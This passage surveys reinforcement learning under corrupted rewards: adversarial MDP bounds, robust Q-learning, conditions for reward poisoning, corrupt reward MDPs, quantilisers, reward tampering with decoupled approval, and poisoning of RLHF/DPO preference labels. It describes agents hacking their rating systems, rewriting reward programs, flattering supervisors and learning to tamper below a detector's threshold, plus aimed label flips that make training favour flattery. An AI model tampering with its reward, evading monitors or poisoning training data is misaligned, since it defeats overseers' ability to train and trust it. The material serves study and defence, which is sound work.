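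Their single measure, C, covers both kinds of corruption. The value of an action is its reward plus the expected value of the next state. The corruption in an episode is H times the largest change the adversary makes to this sum for any state and action. They scale rewards so that each is at most 1/H and a whole episode is worth at most 1. Falsifying the reward for one action then adds at most 1 to C, whereas redirecting an action from the best state to a worthless one can add up to H, because the learner can lose all the reward from the rest of the episode.

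If the transitions stay fixed, a learner can cope with far more. An adversary may choose all the rewards in every episode, and regret on observed rewards still grows only like √T. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, extend results of this kind. Policy optimization adjusts the action probabilities in each state directly, which splits the MDP into one bandit problem per state. When the rewards come from a fixed distribution and an adversary corrupts them by a total of C, the regret is of order

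$$U + \sqrt{UC},$$

where U grows only like log² T and is larger when the best action leads by less. This has the same form as the Tsallis-INF bound and also counts observed rewards, so a bound on true rewards needs an extra 2C.

The same algorithm does better than √T when the adversary's choices are mild, for example when they change little between episodes. Earlier policy optimization methods could do this only if they knew the transitions. Li and colleagues also show that having to learn the transitions adds regret even if the rewards never change, and that the amount depends on how much the possible next states differ in value. For example, if a clarifying question could lead to either of two equally good situations, the assistant doesn't need to know how likely each one is.

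Adversarial transitions are much harder. When transitions are fixed, a policy reaches each state with a fixed frequency, so the learner can use what it saw under one policy to evaluate another. An adversary that chooses new transitions in every episode can make the same policy reach a state almost always in one episode and never in the next. The learner then has to compare whole sequences of choices, and their number grows exponentially with H. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, cite an optimal rate of

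$$\sqrt{(SA)^H K}$$

for S states, A actions and K episodes. With ten states, two actions and 20 steps, the average regret falls below 1 per episode only after about 10²⁶ episodes.

Often, though, only a few steps are vulnerable. The assistant may hand the conversation to an outside routing program at one point and control everything else itself. If the adversary chooses the transitions at Λ consecutive steps, Schlisselberg and colleagues reduce the regret to about

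$$H\sqrt{(SA)^{\Lambda+1} K}.$$

With one such step, the example needs about 160,000 episodes. Each further step multiplies the regret by √(SA), or about 4.5 here. If the steps aren't consecutive, the factor is S√A, or about 14.

Their algorithm records what happened at the vulnerable steps. A policy's chance of reaching a later state may change between episodes, but its chance of reaching that state given a particular routing outcome stays the same. The algorithm learns these fixed probabilities and separately accounts for which outcomes were possible in each episode. It must be told which steps are vulnerable. Without that information, the regret grows like K^(2/3) instead of √K.

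A bound of the form √T + C is useless in this example, because C grows in proportion to the number of conversations when one step in each is altered. But the newer result assumes that the adversary's losses are real. This assumption fits an unreliable router but not a dishonest supervisor, whose marks don't measure how well the assistant did.

### When a share of the rewards is false

The false rewards in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, a share ε picked by coin toss, can be of any size. One reward of a billion would ruin an ordinary average. Maity and Mitra, who wrote the paper, therefore change the Q-learning update to

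$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

where α is the step size, s′ is the next state and $\tilde r(s,a)$ replaces the latest reward. It is a robust average of all the rewards seen so far for that state and action. To compute it, the algorithm splits these rewards in half, uses one half to decide which values count as extreme, and averages the values in the other half that don't.

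This average can still fail when there are few rewards, or occasionally by bad luck. The algorithm therefore replaces any implausibly large average with 0, and it ignores rewards at the start. This initial period lasts about 134,000 steps in a run of a million steps with 100 equally common combinations of state and action and 95% confidence. If one combination comes up only once in a thousand steps, the period lasts longer than the whole run.

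After T steps, the largest error in any Q-value is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T} + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\lambda(1-\gamma)},$$

leaving out further factors in the first term. Here σ limits the standard deviation of honest rewards, and λ is how often the rarest combination of state and action occurs. The first term shrinks with more data, but the second doesn't.

Maity and Mitra prove that an error of order σ√ε/(1 − γ) is unavoidable. For example, let ε = 0.01 and σ = 1. In one environment, an honest reward is 10 once in a hundred times and otherwise 0, so it averages 0.1, which equals σ√ε. In another, honest rewards are always 0, but the adversary writes 10 whenever it can corrupt a reward. Both produce the same data, so any estimate of the average honest reward is off by at least 0.05 in one of them. With γ = 0.99, this error can accumulate to 5 over a long run. The lower bound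 doesn't include the factor 1/λ, which is 100 for 100 equally common combinations. It also doesn't establish whether that factor is necessary, because it assumes the learner sees a reward for every combination at every step.

The example depends on rare, very large rewards. If every reward must lie between 0 and 1, corrupting 1% of them moves an ordinary average by at most about 0.01, so the robust average helps little. If the correct reward for a given action in a given state is always the same, the median recovers it exactly when there is enough data, since most of the observed rewards are correct.

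Maity and Mitra also avoid one difficulty that states create, because they collect all the data with a fixed policy that tries every action. False rewards therefore can't steer the learner away from the states where it would find its mistakes. Their guarantee bounds the error of the final estimates but not the reward lost during learning.

### When the data are already collected

A learner that works from a finished dataset can't collect more observations, so the damage an attacker can do depends on how well the dataset covers each action, especially if the attacker chooses which records to change. An attacker who may rewrite 1% of 100,000 records can change 1,000 of them. If 40,000 records show the assistant asking a clarifying question in some situation, the attacker can shift the average mark for that action by at most 0.025. But if only 800 show it offering a refund, the attacker can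 rewrite them all, whereas random corruption at the same rate would change only about eight.

A cautious learner can subtract from each action's average the most that the attacker could have added. It would subtract 0.025 for the question and the full 1 for the refund. No attack can then trick it into offering refunds, but it won't offer them even when they are the best response. It can still learn a policy whose actions are all common in the data. Ye and colleagues likewise use a pessimistic version of their algorithm for datasets that have already been collected.

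### When an attack is cheap

How much an attacker must change the rewards also depends on the environment. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, consider a strong adversary who knows the environment and wants the learner to follow a target policy. They call the environment attackable for that policy if the adversary can make any learner with sublinear regret follow that policy in almost every episode, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than T.

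They study linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of the features of a state and action. An environment with a separate entry for every state and action is a special case. The environment is attackable exactly when there are false rewards, linear in the same features, that meet these conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action keeps its true reward.
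- In each of those states, the target action's total value under the false rewards is higher than that of every other action by some margin m > 0.
- The false rewards stay within a size limit.

The first condition is included because, as in bandit attacks, only changes away from the target keep the total corruption small. Finding the largest possible m is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.

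In a small example, the assistant starts a two-message conversation by either asking a question or answering at once. Asking earns 0 and always leaves it informed. Answering at once earns 0.2 and leaves it informed 10% of the time. The second message involves no choice and earns 1 if the assistant is informed and 0 otherwise. Asking is therefore worth 1 in total, and answering at once is worth 0.3. The attacker wants the assistant to answer at once and can change any mark by at most 0.5, a type of limit the theorem also allows.

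The attacker can lower the mark for asking to −0.5, but asking still looks worth 0.5 because it leads to the later mark of 1. An attack with a small total change must leave that later mark alone, because the target policy also earns it in a tenth of all conversations. The best margin is therefore 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so no such attack exists. A larger attack could succeed by also lowering the later mark to just under 0.78, for a total change of about 22,000 over a million conversations.

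If answering at once never left the assistant informed, the attack would require little total corruption. The attacker could lower both marks on the asking path by 0.5, so that asking looked worth 0, less than the 0.2 for answering at once. The assistant would soon stop asking, and the attacker would then have almost no marks left to change.

This doesn't contradict the √T + C guarantee, because Wei and colleagues' C also counts the false marks the attacker would have given if the assistant had asked, so it grows in proportion to T.

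Shared features can rule out an attack that uses little corruption, even without a size limit. Suppose marks are linear in the features, and a medium-length answering style has features exactly halfway between those of a short style and a long one. The medium style's mark is then the average of the other two, so it can't beat both. A learner that has seen thousands of honest marks of 0.7 for medium answers will conclude that at least one of the other styles must be worth at least 0.7, and will keep trying them.

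An environment that isn't attackable doesn't protect every learner. The proof shows only that one standard algorithm, the optimistic method LSVI-UCB, resists attacks there that use little corruption. The result also depends on which policy the attacker is targeting, and the attacker may be able to impose a different one with little corruption.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their condition on three simulated control tasks, including one where the attacker wanted a running robot to run backwards. The tasks aren't linear, so they first trained a network to find features that make them approximately linear. This training is random, and the same task came out as attackable in some runs and not in others, so the prediction depends more on the learned features than on the task. The attacker got the behaviour it wanted in 97% to 100% of cases where the condition predicted success, and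 failed in 88% to 93% of cases where it predicted failure. The researchers warn that the prediction may not hold for the original environment.

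## Rewards that are wrong in particular states

An attacker with a limited budget eventually has to stop, but a faulty sensor can give a false reward every time the agent returns to it. The household robot whose reward sensor reads the maximum in the shower gets a false reward at every step it stands there, so over a million steps the total corruption C can approach a million. A regret bound of √T + C, where T is the number of steps, then guarantees nothing. Any guarantee about such errors has to rely on limits on where they occur instead of on their total.

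### The corrupt reward MDP

Everitt and colleagues model this with a corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP. It has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, and a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1 for being in state s. Each state also has a corruption function $c_s$, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

$$\tilde r(s) = c_s(r(s)).$$

The corruption function $c_s$ leaves the reward unchanged in most states. In the shower, it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. In the boat race, the true reward might depend on the boat's finishing position, and $c_s$ raises the observed reward in the lagoon where the boat circles. The formalism also covers a robot that rewires its own reward channel, because the rewired channel is part of the state. It roughly covers a language model that finds a wrong answer its checker always accepts.

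The corruption functions never change. The agent doesn't know these functions or the true rewards, only a class of CRMDPs that includes the real one. Everitt and colleagues evaluate the agent by its worst-case regret, which is its regret on true rewards in the member of the class where that regret is largest.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

If the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, no agent can do much better than the worst one. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image:

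1. Take any environment. In its mirror image, each true reward r(s) becomes 1 − r(s), and each corruption function becomes $c^-_s(x) = c_s(1 - x)$, which undoes the flip before corrupting the reward.
2. The observed rewards are then identical, because $c^-_s(1 - r(s)) = c_s(r(s))$. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves the same way in both.
3. At every step, the true rewards in the two environments add up to 1. If the agent collects G in the original over t steps, it collects t − G in the mirror image.
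4. Let M be the most that any policy can collect in the original and m the least. The best policy in the mirror image collects t − m. The agent's regret is therefore M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image.
5. These two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

The worst policy in the original environment has regret M − m. Applying the argument to the environment where this regret is largest shows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum possible.

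Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.7 for baking cakes. In one possible environment, the true rewards are 0 for the shower and 0.7 for baking. In another, they are 1 and 0.3. Compared with the best policy, a robot that stays in the shower loses 0.7 a step in the first environment, and one that always bakes loses 0.7 a step in the second. A robot that splits its time equally loses 0.35 a step in both, and no policy has a better worst case.

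The mirror image is contrived, since it needs a kitchen sensor that turns 0.3 into 0.7. But the robot can rule it out only by assuming something about how sensors fail. Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising and take it as a reason to make such assumptions explicit. The lower bound in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* also comes from two environments that look identical, but only a fraction ε of the rewards there is corrupted, so the unavoidable error shrinks with ε.

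### Why being suspicious isn't enough

Everitt and colleagues make the natural assumption that corruption is rare. They suppose that the designers can guarantee that some states are safe from corruption, and that at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. They also make the environment easy, which strengthens the negative result that follows. The agent can reach every state and stay in any of them. Good states are also common: for any δ, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of at least 0.5.

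They then compare two agents. One maximises observed reward. The other starts with beliefs about which rewards may be false, updates them as it explores, and maximises the true reward it expects. The second looks much safer, but with n risky states the average regret of both can reach

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

per step, even if only two states are corrupt.

Suppose a robot can live in any of ten rooms, whose observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. An agent of the first kind picks the room that reads 1. A suspicious agent may distrust a perfect score and pick the one that reads 0.9. Whichever room it prefers, there is an environment with the same readings in which that room is really worth 0.1 and the room that reads 0.1 is really worth 1. Only two rooms are corrupt, the other eight readings are correct, and the robot loses 0.9 at every step. (If it prefers the room that reads 0.1, it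 loses 0.9 without any corruption.)

More experience doesn't help, because after one visit to each room the robot has seen every reading it will ever see. An agent that doubts its readings will still do as well as possible on average if its beliefs about sensor faults are accurate, but it has to get those beliefs from something other than the readings.

### Learning about a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it can learn the shower's reward only where the sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is decoupled feedback. While the agent is in state s, it receives a report about the reward of another state s′, chosen at random, or ⊥ if s gives no information about s′. A corrupt state can falsify any report the agent receives there, but not reports it receives elsewhere.

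Their smallest example has two states, here a hall and a kitchen, whose true rewards are each 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one of the two is corrupt.

| Feedback | Reports received in the hall | Reports received in the kitchen | Possible true rewards (hall, kitchen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | Hall 0, kitchen 1 | Hall 0, kitchen 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | Hall 0, kitchen ⊥ | Hall ⊥, kitchen 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

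With decoupled feedback, the agent can rule out every answer except (0, 1), because any other answer would mean that both places had produced a false report, which the agent knows is impossible. With ordinary feedback, it can rule out only (1, 0), the one answer that would make both readings false.

In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of a state that it can observe either from one safe state or from more than 2q states. A report from a safe state is correct by assumption. With more than 2q reports, the correct ones outnumber the false ones, just as a group of 2f + 1 supervisors can outvote f members who silently send wrong marks. If four states may be corrupt, reports from nine states are enough. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state is observed only from itself, so the condition holds only when there is no corruption.

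Once the agent knows the true rewards, its average regret falls towards zero. The proof assumes that the agent moves at random until it has received every report from every state. The resulting limit on learning time is finite but too large to be practical, at about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps for a 5 × 5 grid with four moves.

Everitt and colleagues use the condition to compare existing ways of teaching an agent what people want. A supervisor who occasionally evaluates situations while the agent is in the lab can provide the safe observer. Stories about what people value can provide many observers, because the agent can hear a story about a shower almost anywhere. Watching a person act is less reliable, because the person's choices mostly reveal the value of nearby states. Suppose a camera fault in one room makes every action look like an attempt to stay, and the robot sees the person leave half the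 time. The person may like the room and often fail to stay, or dislike it and often fail to leave. If the robot thinks faults are unlikely, it concludes that the person likes the room, and the robot stays there permanently.

### Who vouches for the observers?

The theorem takes the safe states as given, so somebody has to guarantee that they are safe. This is a much smaller task than securing the reward in every state, as ordinary reinforcement learning implicitly requires, but it is the same kind of task and may be hard even in a lab. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) argues that an agent can influence any feedback mechanism that exists in the same world as the agent, including the people who give the feedback. For example, a supervisor in a lab can still be given a misleading account of what the robot did, even though the lab keeps steam out of the robot's sensor.

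The majority vote fails if the observers share a fault. If five of nine rooms use the same camera, a fault in that camera corrupts most of the reports. If all nine reports come from one supervisor who wrongly thinks the shower is good for the robot, they all agree and are all false. All nine observers then count as corrupt in the theorem, so q is nine and the agent would need nineteen observers. The agent can't detect the problem, because everything it sees is consistent with no corruption. Everitt and colleagues say that their limit on q suits sensor faults, which depend on where the agent is, and that systematic misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

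The agent also has to identify its current state correctly. If a fault in the shower makes the robot register its location as the lab, it will rely on the wrong reports. Everitt and colleagues leave this question open. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* allows false readings of the next state, but only at random steps, so its model doesn't cover a sensor that always misreads one particular place.

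### Picking at random among good-looking states

Even without other observers, the agent can avoid relying on a single reading that may be false. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed agents called quantilisers, which choose at random from among the best options instead of taking the top one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program told to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash if it maximised its winnings and ignored everything else.

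In the version by Everitt and colleagues, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random, and stays there. Suppose there are n risky states and no safe ones. Since good states are common, the proof counts on at least (1 − δ)n states reaching the list. In the worst case, q of these are corrupt and worth nothing, and the rest are worth only δ. The expected true reward per step is then at least

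$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)\,n}\right).$$

A higher δ makes the honest states on the list better but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which limits the average regret to

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/n}\right)^2.$$

For 100 risky states of which four may be corrupt, √(4/100) is 0.2, so the best threshold is 0.8:

| Threshold δ | States on the list | Chance of an honest state | Guaranteed reward | Limit on regret |
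|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 46/50 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16/20 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6/10 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.96 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two agents that settle on a single favourite can lose 0.99 per step in the same situation. If only one state in a thousand can be corrupt, the limit on the quantiliser's loss falls to 0.06 per step.

Randomness helps here because corrupt states tend to be the ones the agent prefers. The false rewards that matter are those that make a state look best, so an agent that always chooses the best-looking state will choose a corrupt one. If the corrupt states were scattered at random, choosing at random would gain nothing.

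Taking random actions doesn't protect an agent as well as quantilising does. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward slightly below 1, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one ends up in the corrupt state nearly all the time. A quantiliser chooses at random between the two states rather than among the hundred actions, so it picks the uncorrupted state half the time.

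Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid. One corrupt tile reads 1 and is worth 0, one to four goal tiles are worth 0.9, and empty tiles are worth 0.1. After a million steps, averaged over 100 runs, the true reward per step was:

| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning (random, but favours better-looking actions) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
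| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 per step throughout, because the agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantiliser did far better with two or four goals, but its results varied a lot between runs because each run settled on either a goal or the corrupt tile.

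The results for one goal are odd. No tile is worth between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds should produce the same list of two tiles and an average of about 0.45. The scores at 0.5 and 0.8 are much lower, probably because of how the program explored or estimated rewards. The regret bound requires good states to be common, so it doesn't apply to this grid, where most tiles are poor.

That requirement is the method's weak point. If only three states are truly good and four corrupt ones look just as good, the quantiliser is more likely to pick a corrupt one. Most tasks also don't let an agent earn reward by staying put. Everitt and colleagues give a general version that chooses between policies and favours those that earn reward in many states. Its bound is often weak, because an agent that travels between good states spends little time in each, and they describe the algorithm as unsuitable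 for practical use. They speculate that a quantiliser would do well in the boat race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a slightly lower threshold would include many ways of finishing the race.

### Finding the states that stand out

In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues avoid using extra observers or random choice by assuming that true rewards change gradually between states. The designers supply a distance between states, and the true rewards of two states may differ by no more than that distance.

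Suppose the observed rewards in five rooms in a row are 0.3, 0.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, and true rewards can change by at most 0.1 from one room to the next. The middle room conflicts with all four others, which don't conflict with each other. The algorithm ranks the rooms by how badly they conflict with the rest and marks them as corrupt, starting with the worst, until no conflicts remain. Here it marks only the middle room. That room's true reward must be 0.5, because it can be at most 0.1 above the second room's 0.4 and at most 0.1 below the fourth room's 0.6.

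Mancuso and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every corrupt state if each corrupt state conflicts more with the honest states than any honest state conflicts with all the others. For each corrupt state, the agent then learns from the lowest reward consistent with those of its honest neighbours. In two small grids, an agent trained on the corrupt rewards earned a true return of 48, while one that used the algorithm reached the optimum of 64 but needed about twice as many episodes as an agent that saw the true rewards.

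These grids suit the method because the true reward falls steadily with distance from the goal. The reward for a treasure chest in an empty room would look corrupt unless the designers allowed for such jumps, but allowing for them would also let false rewards through. The method can also miss corruption that covers a whole region. For example, if the sensor reads too high everywhere on one floor, rooms in the middle of that floor still agree with their neighbours.

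### When the agent can change the reward process

In a CRMDP the faults are there from the start, whereas *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that can alter the program that computes their reward. At step t, the agent observes the reward that the current program $\Theta_t$ assigns to the state, while the designers intend a fixed program $\Theta_*$. The next program depends on the current one, the user's corrections and the agent's actions. The agent tampers if it breaks the conditions under which the user expects the program to end up as intended. By this definition the boat doesn't tamper, because it only exploits a badly chosen score.

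In one example, an agent should collect diamonds, but its program initially rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

One remedy is to have the agent judge every plan by its current program, so that changing the program later doesn't make a plan look better. If the agent expects its later choices to follow the changed program, it avoids the user to protect its current goal and goes on collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though the program will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles, and it collects diamonds once the user has corrected it. This holds only if rewards depend on the state alone and the program affects nothing except the agent's choices.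 An agent that wanted to win someone's trust, for instance, might rewrite its program to look cooperative.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupled feedback to this problem. A supervisor rates how good an action would be in the long run, so the agent only has to maximise its next rating. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

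Suppose the assistant can either answer a customer, which deserves a rating of 1, or hack the rating system, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If it asks for a rating of the action it takes, answering scores 1 and hacking scores 10, so it learns to hack. With decoupled approval, it asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes. If it is equally likely to take either action, answering is rated 1 or 11, for an average of 6, and hacking is rated 0 or 10, for an average of 5. Hacking adds 5 to both averages, so answering still scores higher and the assistant learns to answer.

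The same cancellation works for any policy. If d(k) is the deserved rating of the action k in the question, b is the amount that tampering adds, and g(k) is the change to the policy's settings that makes k more likely, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[(d(k)+b)\,g(k)] = \mathbb{E}[d(k)\,g(k)] + \mathbb{E}[b]\;\mathbb{E}[g(k)].$$

The two terms separate because b depends on the action taken, which is independent of k. The last factor is zero because a policy's actions can't all become more likely at once.

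They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which Kumar and colleagues store the feedback as the distance between two blocks. The agent's task is to collect apples, but it can also push the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
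| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with rewards it can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that an agent with nothing to gain from tampering still knocks the blocks in about 6% of episodes. Most of the improvement over standard learning came from approval alone. An agent that maximizes only its next rating doesn't seek out blocks, though it uses one if it reaches it on the way to an apple. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The results average only two training runs per method. The simulated supervisor was also unusually reliable, because its ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards.

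The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent it hadn't been trained on. The agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise only the ratings of questions about those same actions. If the assistant flatters the supervisor until the supervisor comes to like flattery, every later question about flattery gets a higher rating, whichever action the assistant is taking at the time. They suspect that the method can still work if the policy rarely takes such actions, but they haven't proved it.

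## Corrupted human preference labels

In most of the examples so far, a supervisor scored each answer. In RLHF, people usually have the easier task of choosing the better of two responses. They can still choose wrongly, by accident or on purpose. A single comparison also doesn't show how much better the preferred response is, so the learner has to infer that from how often raters disagree. Honest disagreement and wrong labels therefore affect the estimate in much the same way.

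### From comparisons to rewards

The standard way to turn comparisons into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward r and assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. The learner estimates the gap from the labels. If 880 out of 1,000 raters prefer a clear answer to a flattering one, the estimate is ln(880/120), or about 2. The learner can estimate only gaps, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

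Most responses in a real dataset appear in very few comparisons, so developers train a reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) show in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* that if rewards are a weighted sum of features, this amounts to logistic regression (a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes) on the difference between the two responses' features.

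They show the same for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO replaces r(y) with β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives response y, π₀(y) is the probability under the model it started from, and β sets how strongly training penalises departures from that starting model.

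During training, each label pulls the estimated gap towards the response it favours, and it pulls harder the more surprising it is under the current estimate. If A is ahead by 3, a label for A pulls with a force of 0.05 and a label for B pulls the other way with a force of 0.95. A wrong label in a comparison this clear-cut therefore pulls about 20 times as hard as a right one. Flipping a label changes the total pull by exactly 1, whatever the current estimate. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves the equivalent result for DPO with linear features.

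### Random flips and aimed flips

Suppose the assistant's developers have 50,000 comparisons, and only the 1,000 above compare the clear answer with the flattering one. If 20% of all labels flip at random, the clear answer keeps about 704 of its 880 votes and gains 24 of the other 120. It now leads 728 to 272, and the estimated gap falls from 2.0 to 1.0. The clear answer still wins, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

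If an attacker flips 500 of the 880 votes for the clear answer, that answer loses 380 to 620. The estimated gap becomes −0.49, so training favours flattery. The attacker flipped 1% of the dataset, compared with 20% for the random flips.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If developers know that each label flips with probability ε, they can correct the loss. Let ℓ be the usual loss for a label and ℓ′ the loss if the label pointed the other way. The corrected loss is

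$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

This equals the loss on the honest label when averaged over the random flips. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, applies this kind of correction to DPO. In the example, ε is 0.2, so each label counts as 1.33 votes for the response it favours and −0.33 votes for the other. The clear answer's 728 votes become 1.33 × 728 − 0.33 × 272 = 880, its total before the flips.

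The denominator is Youden's index for a rater whose error rates are both ε. As with the careless supervisor, dividing by it removes the bias but increases the noise. Here the developers need about five times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

Under the published guarantee for robust DPO, the trained policy's shortfall in reward shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues prove a rate of 1/√n for the same kind of corruption, so halving their bound takes four times as many comparisons rather than sixteen times as many.

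Developers rarely know the flip rate unless they cause the flips. To protect raters' privacy, they can flip each label at random with a chosen probability, so that no single label reveals what the rater thought. Zhou and colleagues show that an adversary then does more harm by changing labels after this step than before it, because the correction for the random flips also amplifies the later changes. With a flip probability of ε = 0.2, the correction multiplies the effect of a vote changed after the privacy step by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the adversary changes the vote before that step, the random flips first shrink its average effect to 0.6, and the correction restores it to 1.

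The correction doesn't help against aimed flips. The overall flip rate in the attacked dataset is 1%, and correcting for that rate moves the gap from −0.49 to −0.50.

### Treating bad labels as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, don't assume a flip rate. Their method, R³M, gives each comparison i its own error term δᵢ and assumes that most of these terms are zero. It chooses the rewards and the error terms together to minimise

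$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{winner}_i) - r(\text{loser}_i) + \delta_i\big) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|\Big].$$

A positive δᵢ explains a surprising label as the rater's error, so the rewards don't have to account for it. The penalty λ stops the method from explaining every label this way. For given rewards, the best error term is

$$\delta_i = \max\Big\{\log\big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda} - 1\big) - \big(r(\text{winner}_i) - r(\text{loser}_i)\big),\; 0\Big\}.$$

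This caps the force of every label at λ. With λ = 0.5, the method doesn't change the force of a label that agrees with the current rewards. A label that contradicts a lead of 3 has a force of 0.5 instead of 0.95.

The estimated gaps for the clear answer, treating its 1,000 comparisons by themselves, come out as follows:

| Votes (clear : flattering) | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss, using the dataset's flip rate | R³M, λ = 0.5 |
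|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 880 : 120 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 20% random flips, 728 : 272 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 500 aimed flips, 380 : 620 | −0.49 | −0.50 | −0.82 |

R³M recovers about half of the performance lost to random label flips. When most labels are false, it treats the correct ones as outliers and increases the error.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that, if s of the n labels are outliers, the average squared error in the estimated reward gaps is at most of order (s + m)/n, where m is the number of combinations of prompt and response. With 10,000 combinations, up to about 10,000 outliers don't change the order of the error. But if outliers are a fixed share of the data, the bound never falls below that share. The theorem uses a penalty that corresponds to λ = 1 here, which makes every δᵢ zero, so R³M becomes the ordinary method. The result therefore shows that a few outliers do limited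 harm, but not that the error terms reduce that harm.

The evidence for the error terms comes from experiments in which Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on comparisons generated from the true reward, with three kinds of error at three levels each. The first kind was most common in close comparisons, the second came from judging mainly by the end of a movement, and the third flipped the clearest comparisons. R³M had a higher average return than the ordinary loss in 26 of the 27 cases, though many differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In one of the largest improvements, a hopping robot trained on very noisy labels went from 36% to 65% of the return achieved by training on the true reward. When the clearest comparisons were flipped at the highest rate, no robot reached 30% with either method.

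They also combined R³M with DPO to train the language model Llama-2 7B for dialogue and summarisation. Another language model, Claude 3, preferred the outputs to those from ordinary DPO, even when the researchers added no errors to the labels. They take this as a sign that both datasets already contained some corrupted labels.

### Down-weighting uncertain comparisons online

R³M works on a finished dataset, whereas *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, by Ni and Lai, studies a learner that collects comparisons during training. In each of K episodes, the learner tries a policy, and a rater compares the outcome with a fixed reference. A strong adversary sees each honest label and may flip it, up to C times in total. The learner limits the effect of these flips with the same uncertainty weighting used in linear bandits.

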